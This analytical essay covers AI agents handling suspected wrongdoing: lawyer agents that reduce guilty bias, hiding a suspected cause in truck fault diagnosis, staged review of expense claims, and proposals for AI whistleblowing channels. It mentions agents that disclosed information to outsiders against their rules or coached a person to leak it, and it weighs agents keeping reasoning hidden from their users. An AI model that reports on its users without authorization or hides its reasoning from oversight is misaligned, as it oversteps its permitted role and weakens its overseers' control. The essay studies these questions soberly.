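Models that predict verdicts usually take the facts from a written judgment. Jeong and Lee (2026) argue in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that those facts largely repeat the prosecution's account and that models treat them as neutral. Jeong and Lee call the result guilty bias.

Their remedy, OBJECTION, gives one language model two roles, judge and defence lawyer. As judge, the model checks whether the defendant's conduct meets the definition of an offence, then whether something such as self-defence justified it, and finally whether the defendant was responsible for it, given their age or mental state. At each step it gives a provisional answer. As lawyer, it then writes the best objection it can support from the stated facts, or reports that it has none, and as judge it answers again. An answer in the defendant's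 favour at any step ends the case in an acquittal.

In one real case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife, threatened to kill the defendant and cut him. After somebody took the knife away, the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police arrived, and the man died. The judge first called this excessive, because the danger had passed once the knife was gone. The lawyer pointed out that the man had kept struggling and making threats, and that the defendant had called the police twice and begged them to hurry. The judge then accepted self-defence, although the lawyer had added no new facts.

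Jeong and Lee tested the method on 3,412 South Korean judgments, 2,121 of them acquittals. The table compares three small models with and without the lawyer.

| Model | Innocent defendants found guilty | Guilty defendants acquitted | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% without, 17% with | 10% without, 31% with | 44% without, 78% with |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% without, 46% with | 45% without, 19% with | 60% without, 64% with |
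| Gemma-2-9B | 90% without, 30% with | 1% without, 36% with | 43% without, 68% with |

The last column is calculated from the error rates and the number of cases of each kind. Without the lawyer, Qwen convicted 90 percent of the guilty and 84 percent of the innocent. Its guilty verdicts therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which made them almost worthless as evidence. With the lawyer, the ratio rose to about 4.

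The effect varied widely between models. Llama found more innocent people guilty with the lawyer than without. Among commercial models, the rate of false guilty verdicts fell from 77 to 62 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 60 to 58 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

The gain in accuracy also depends on how many defendants are guilty. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 are. At Qwen's error rates, the lawyer would save 68 innocent people from a guilty verdict but acquit 192 more guilty ones, so total errors would rise. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Jeong and Lee begin their paper with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The lawyer would be an improvement by that standard, because it would acquit about three more guilty people for each innocent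 person it saved.

A second opinion does not by itself prevent wrongful convictions. On a different set of cases, Qwen convicted 39 percent of innocent defendants without a lawyer, 23 percent with one, and 56 percent with a neutral critic instead. This fits O'Brien's finding that people became less biased when they had to argue for the suspect's innocence. But the lawyer also raised wrongful acquittals on these cases from 2 to 22 percent, and Jeong and Lee describe it as "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer". When they added the lawyer to a model already fine-tuned with other researchers' methods to recognise innocence, the combination acquitted nearly everybody.

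Some of the wrongful acquittals had little to do with the lawyer's arguments. Most came at the first step, and in about two thirds of those, Qwen answered that the conduct was not an offence after concluding in its reasoning that it was.

The lawyer can also use only what is in the file, so it has no findings to quote about an alibi the police never checked.

### Hiding the suspected cause

An agent often starts work because a person already suspects something. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. People who report a fault sometimes add a guess about its cause, and in early experiments a single agent fixated on such guesses.

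The new system separates the symptoms in each report from the suspected cause. A model rewrites the symptoms in neutral terms for all the analysts, which are separate sessions of the same language model. Only one analyst receives the suspected cause, and it must look for evidence both for and against that cause. The others use different methods, such as tracing a fault backwards through the code. Every analyst has to list evidence against its own hypothesis or state that it found none.

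The system listed the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in ten of 12 past incidents, compared with eight for a single agent with the same model and tools. It cost about nine times as much, with a median of $8.69 per incident compared with $0.94.

Seegers and colleagues did not test separately whether hiding the suspected cause helped. The single agent also had a different budget, instructions and output format, and only six of the 12 reports contained a suspected cause. A direct test would be to run the full system twice on the same incidents and let every analyst read the suspected cause in the second run.

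The evidence for this feature therefore comes from individual incidents. In one, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a forbidden drop. The person reporting it had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory. An analyst that had not seen the theory worked out that the extra speed had switched off the truck's search for dangerous terrain, which was the real fault. In another incident, only the analyst that received the human's theory found the explanation that both engineers judging the results rated fully correct, so discarding the theory altogether would have meant missing that explanation.

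The neutral rewrite has to keep what the person saw and leave out their conclusions. Nobody could have solved the first incident without knowing that the truck had gone too fast. A complaint that an employee "stole 4,000 files" should reach the other analysts as a report that her account copied 4,000 files. If the complainant words a guess as an observation, the model may pass on the guess.

The system also ranks a hypothesis higher when several analysts reach it. The analysts are all the same model reading the same timeline, so their conclusions are not independent. The correct explanation of the ramp incident ranked only third because only one analyst had found it.

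### Reviewing expense claims in stages

An agent could review people's records in a similar way, by reading the accusation last. Suppose somebody complains that Dana, a sales manager, charges private dinners to the company.

1. The agent receives the claims of Dana and nine other managers, without their names or the complaint. It notices that one manager claimed four Saturday dinners for two, £612 in all, and named no client. It records a 10 percent chance that the claims are improper.
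2. It lists innocent explanations. The manager may have taken clients out during weekend trade fairs, or paid with the wrong card and refunded the company. The dinners may not even have been on Saturdays, if the records show when the bank processed the payments.
3. It names evidence that would separate these explanations, as in the table below.
4. It obtains that evidence, revises its estimate and saves it.
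5. Only then does it read the complaint. It records any change of mind and the reason.

| Evidence to request | Private dinners | Client dinners | Wrong card, since refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar and trade fair dates | Usually no work that day | Work on the same dates | Usually no work that day |
| Payments back to the company | None | None | A matching refund |
| Original receipts | Confirm the Saturdays | May show other dates | Confirm the Saturdays |

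Suppose the calendar shows trade fairs on three of the four weekends, and that this is 12 times as likely if the claims are proper as if they are improper. The odds that they are improper fall from 1:9 to 1:108, a probability of just under 1 percent. Next, suppose the complaint is that a colleague saw Dana at one of the restaurants with her husband. If that is ten times as likely when the claims are improper, the probability rises to about 8 percent. The reported sighting is a good reason to ask Dana about that one dinner. A complaint that "everyone knows she cheats" would have barely changed the probability.

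Showing the evidence in stages helps an agent that would otherwise see the trade fairs as Dana's cover story. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need the stages, because multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. Including the other managers' expense claims also helps, because a request to examine only one person's spending hints that somebody suspects her. If the agent can search the company's email, it may find the complaint, so the system has to block access to the complaint until the agent has saved its first judgment.

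Researchers have tested some of the five steps, but none of these studies tested all five together. Their order follows linear sequential unmasking, a procedure for human examiners. Withholding notes, asking for counterexamples and arguing for the defence each helped some language models on other tasks. Seegers and colleagues never showed the suspected cause to most of their analysts, so we cannot tell from their work whether an agent judges more fairly when it reads an accusation last.

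### Rules against enforcing the law

Even a careful agent will sometimes be wrong, so developers also restrict what their models may do about a suspicion. Lynch and colleagues report that OpenAI forbids its models to pursue additional goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". If a user asks for help with something illegal, the model should refuse. Similarly, under Anthropic's rules, Claude can "raise concerns before undertaking a task" or decline to continue, but it should not take unauthorized action with the user's data.

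OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of its rules and of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than autonomously pursue OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. The October 27, 2025 version of the *Model Spec* also commits OpenAI to safeguarding users' privacy. Sending a user's files to the police on a hunch would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

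Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the company treats its constitution for Claude as the "final authority" on how the model should behave. But *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is written for general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A firm that uses a specialised model to look for fraud should therefore check which rules apply. Lynch and colleagues say that Google has published no comparable rules for Gemini.

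Agents do not always follow rules, as the simulated disclosures to investors and outside researchers showed, so companies can also limit an agent's tools. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which the essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes, recommends against giving such models powerful tools where they may read what looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution. This advice is hard to apply to an auditing agent, because its job is to find such evidence. A company could still let the agent read its accounts but not email anyone outside the company. That would block direct messages, but the agent could still coach a person to pass the information on, as Atlas did.

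Refusal has a drawback when the suspicion is right. An agent that stops helping a fraudulent founder avoids becoming his accomplice, but his investors still don't know about the fraud.

### The case for an official channel

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies developing AI give the agents already working for them an official channel for reporting misconduct and train them to use it well. As agents take over more of the research, employees may no longer know enough about daily operations to notice misconduct, and those who do notice it risk their careers by reporting it.

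In the essay's main example, an agent improving a company's training software discovers that an outside account has permission to reach unreleased models. It traces that permission to its own user, who has also switched off the alarms for unauthorized access. An agent should normally raise such a concern with its user, but here that would warn the likely thief, so the agent sends its evidence to the company's internal reporting channel instead.

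In a second example, someone has removed three cases from a safety test with the note "remove flaky tests". The agent investigates before deciding whether to report this. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change, an earlier record describes the unreliable tests, and better tests have replaced them, so it files no report.

For such a channel to be useful, reports need to be calibrated to the evidence, so that of the cases an agent calls 80 percent likely, about 80 percent turn out to be real. *AIs as Whistleblowers* concedes that it is unclear whether current systems can investigate and report appropriately, and calls for tests. It also lists serious objections:

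- False reports could bury the genuine ones and create mistrust among staff.
- To avoid warning a suspect, an agent might need a private workspace and reasoning that its user cannot see, which would also help an agent that was pursuing harmful aims of its own.
- Employees could plant evidence to damage a colleague, and a company could sabotage its own channel.
- Ordinary monitoring might have caught the problem anyway.

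Secrecy also makes innocent explanations harder to test, because the easiest test is often to ask the person concerned. An agent that must not alert the user cannot learn that a manager approved something in conversation, and may keep collecting evidence against someone who could have explained it in a minute.

In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose tighter rules. An agent would report first to the company's compliance staff, and to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter was urgent or the first step had failed. It would report only wrongdoing by the organisation that makes or deploys it. They would keep information about users confidential, much as a doctor treats information about patients, with limited exceptions that still need public debate. They would also protect the source's identity and penalise abuse of the reporting channel.

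A report would count as whistleblowing only after someone checked that its claim was coherent and that reliable evidence did not contradict it. This is a low bar, because a false accusation can be coherent and fit every record, as many of those at the Post Office did. A better check would also test how well the records fit an innocent explanation.

### Missed wrongdoing and false accusations

How sure an agent should be depends on who receives the report. If the agent's probabilities are calibrated, reporting does more good than harm when the probability of wrongdoing exceeds

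harm of a false report / (harm of a false report + harm of missing real wrongdoing)

If a false report to the police does ten times as much harm as missing a case, the agent should be at least 91 percent sure of wrongdoing before it calls them. If a discreet colleague can clear up a false alarm in an afternoon, missing a case might be 20 times worse than the false alarm, and a 5 percent chance of wrongdoing is enough to involve the colleague. Dana's dinners, at 8 percent, would justify a question from that colleague but not a call to the police.

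This favours internal channels, unless the people who run them are under suspicion. But a low threshold also produces a lot of work. The agents in the earlier example of a million reviews made 10,890 reports. If each report took two hours to check, the checking would occupy about 12 people for a year. They would clear 11 honest people for every fraud they found, so they could easily start to skim the reports.

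### What the human reviewer sees

Internal reporting is safer only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models could affect criminal cases in England and Wales. It identifies 17 kinds of risk and 15 police tasks that the models could perform, such as drafting witness statements and summarising cases for prosecutors.

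In one trial, Hertfordshire police used a model to turn interviews into witness statements. A draft described a woman as "of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described her. Calder and colleagues note that catching a model's additions and omissions depends partly on the memory of people who were at the interview. A prosecutor or fraud reviewer who was not there has only the text, and an invented detail can make a weak case look strong enough to charge.

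The model can also make separate pieces of evidence look more alike. If several officers attended an incident, the model might turn their accounts into nearly identical statements. A lawyer could then suggest collusion, and a reviewer could no longer tell how closely the original accounts agreed.

Sometimes the reviewer does not know that a model was involved. In 2025, West Midlands Police helped bring about a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a football match, partly on the basis of inaccurate intelligence. The chief constable later wrote that an erroneous result about a match with West Ham had come from Microsoft's Copilot. The force had believed it came from a Google search.

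Calder and colleagues analysed risks rather than running an experiment, so their work cannot show how often reviewers miss such errors. The truck study gives some idea of how hard reviewing is. Two engineers who had the correct repair in front of them still disagreed about the system's explanations. One accepted at least one explanation in nine of the 12 cases, and the other did so in only four. Reviewing a suspected fraud is probably harder, because the reviewer has no correct answer to compare with.

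Checking each sentence of an agent's report will not reveal what the agent left out. An agent could truthfully write that Dana claimed four Saturday dinners for two, named no client and spent £612. A reviewer who compared this with the receipts would find no mistake and never learn about the trade fairs. The reviewer needs the original records, the explanations that the agent rejected and the means to look for others. She should also write down her own view of the records before she reads the agent's conclusion, as in staged disclosure. Police who use models to draft statements may have to keep and disclose every version, which adds to their workload but lets a reviewer see what changed.

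A reviewer who sees only an agent's reports also learns nothing about the wrongdoing it missed. Checking a random sample of the people the agent cleared would hardly help when fraud is rare. In the example of a million reviews, only about one in ten samples of 1,000 cleared people would include a fraudster. The company would learn more by planting invented cases among the real ones, some fraudulent and some odd but innocent, and counting how many of each the agent reports.
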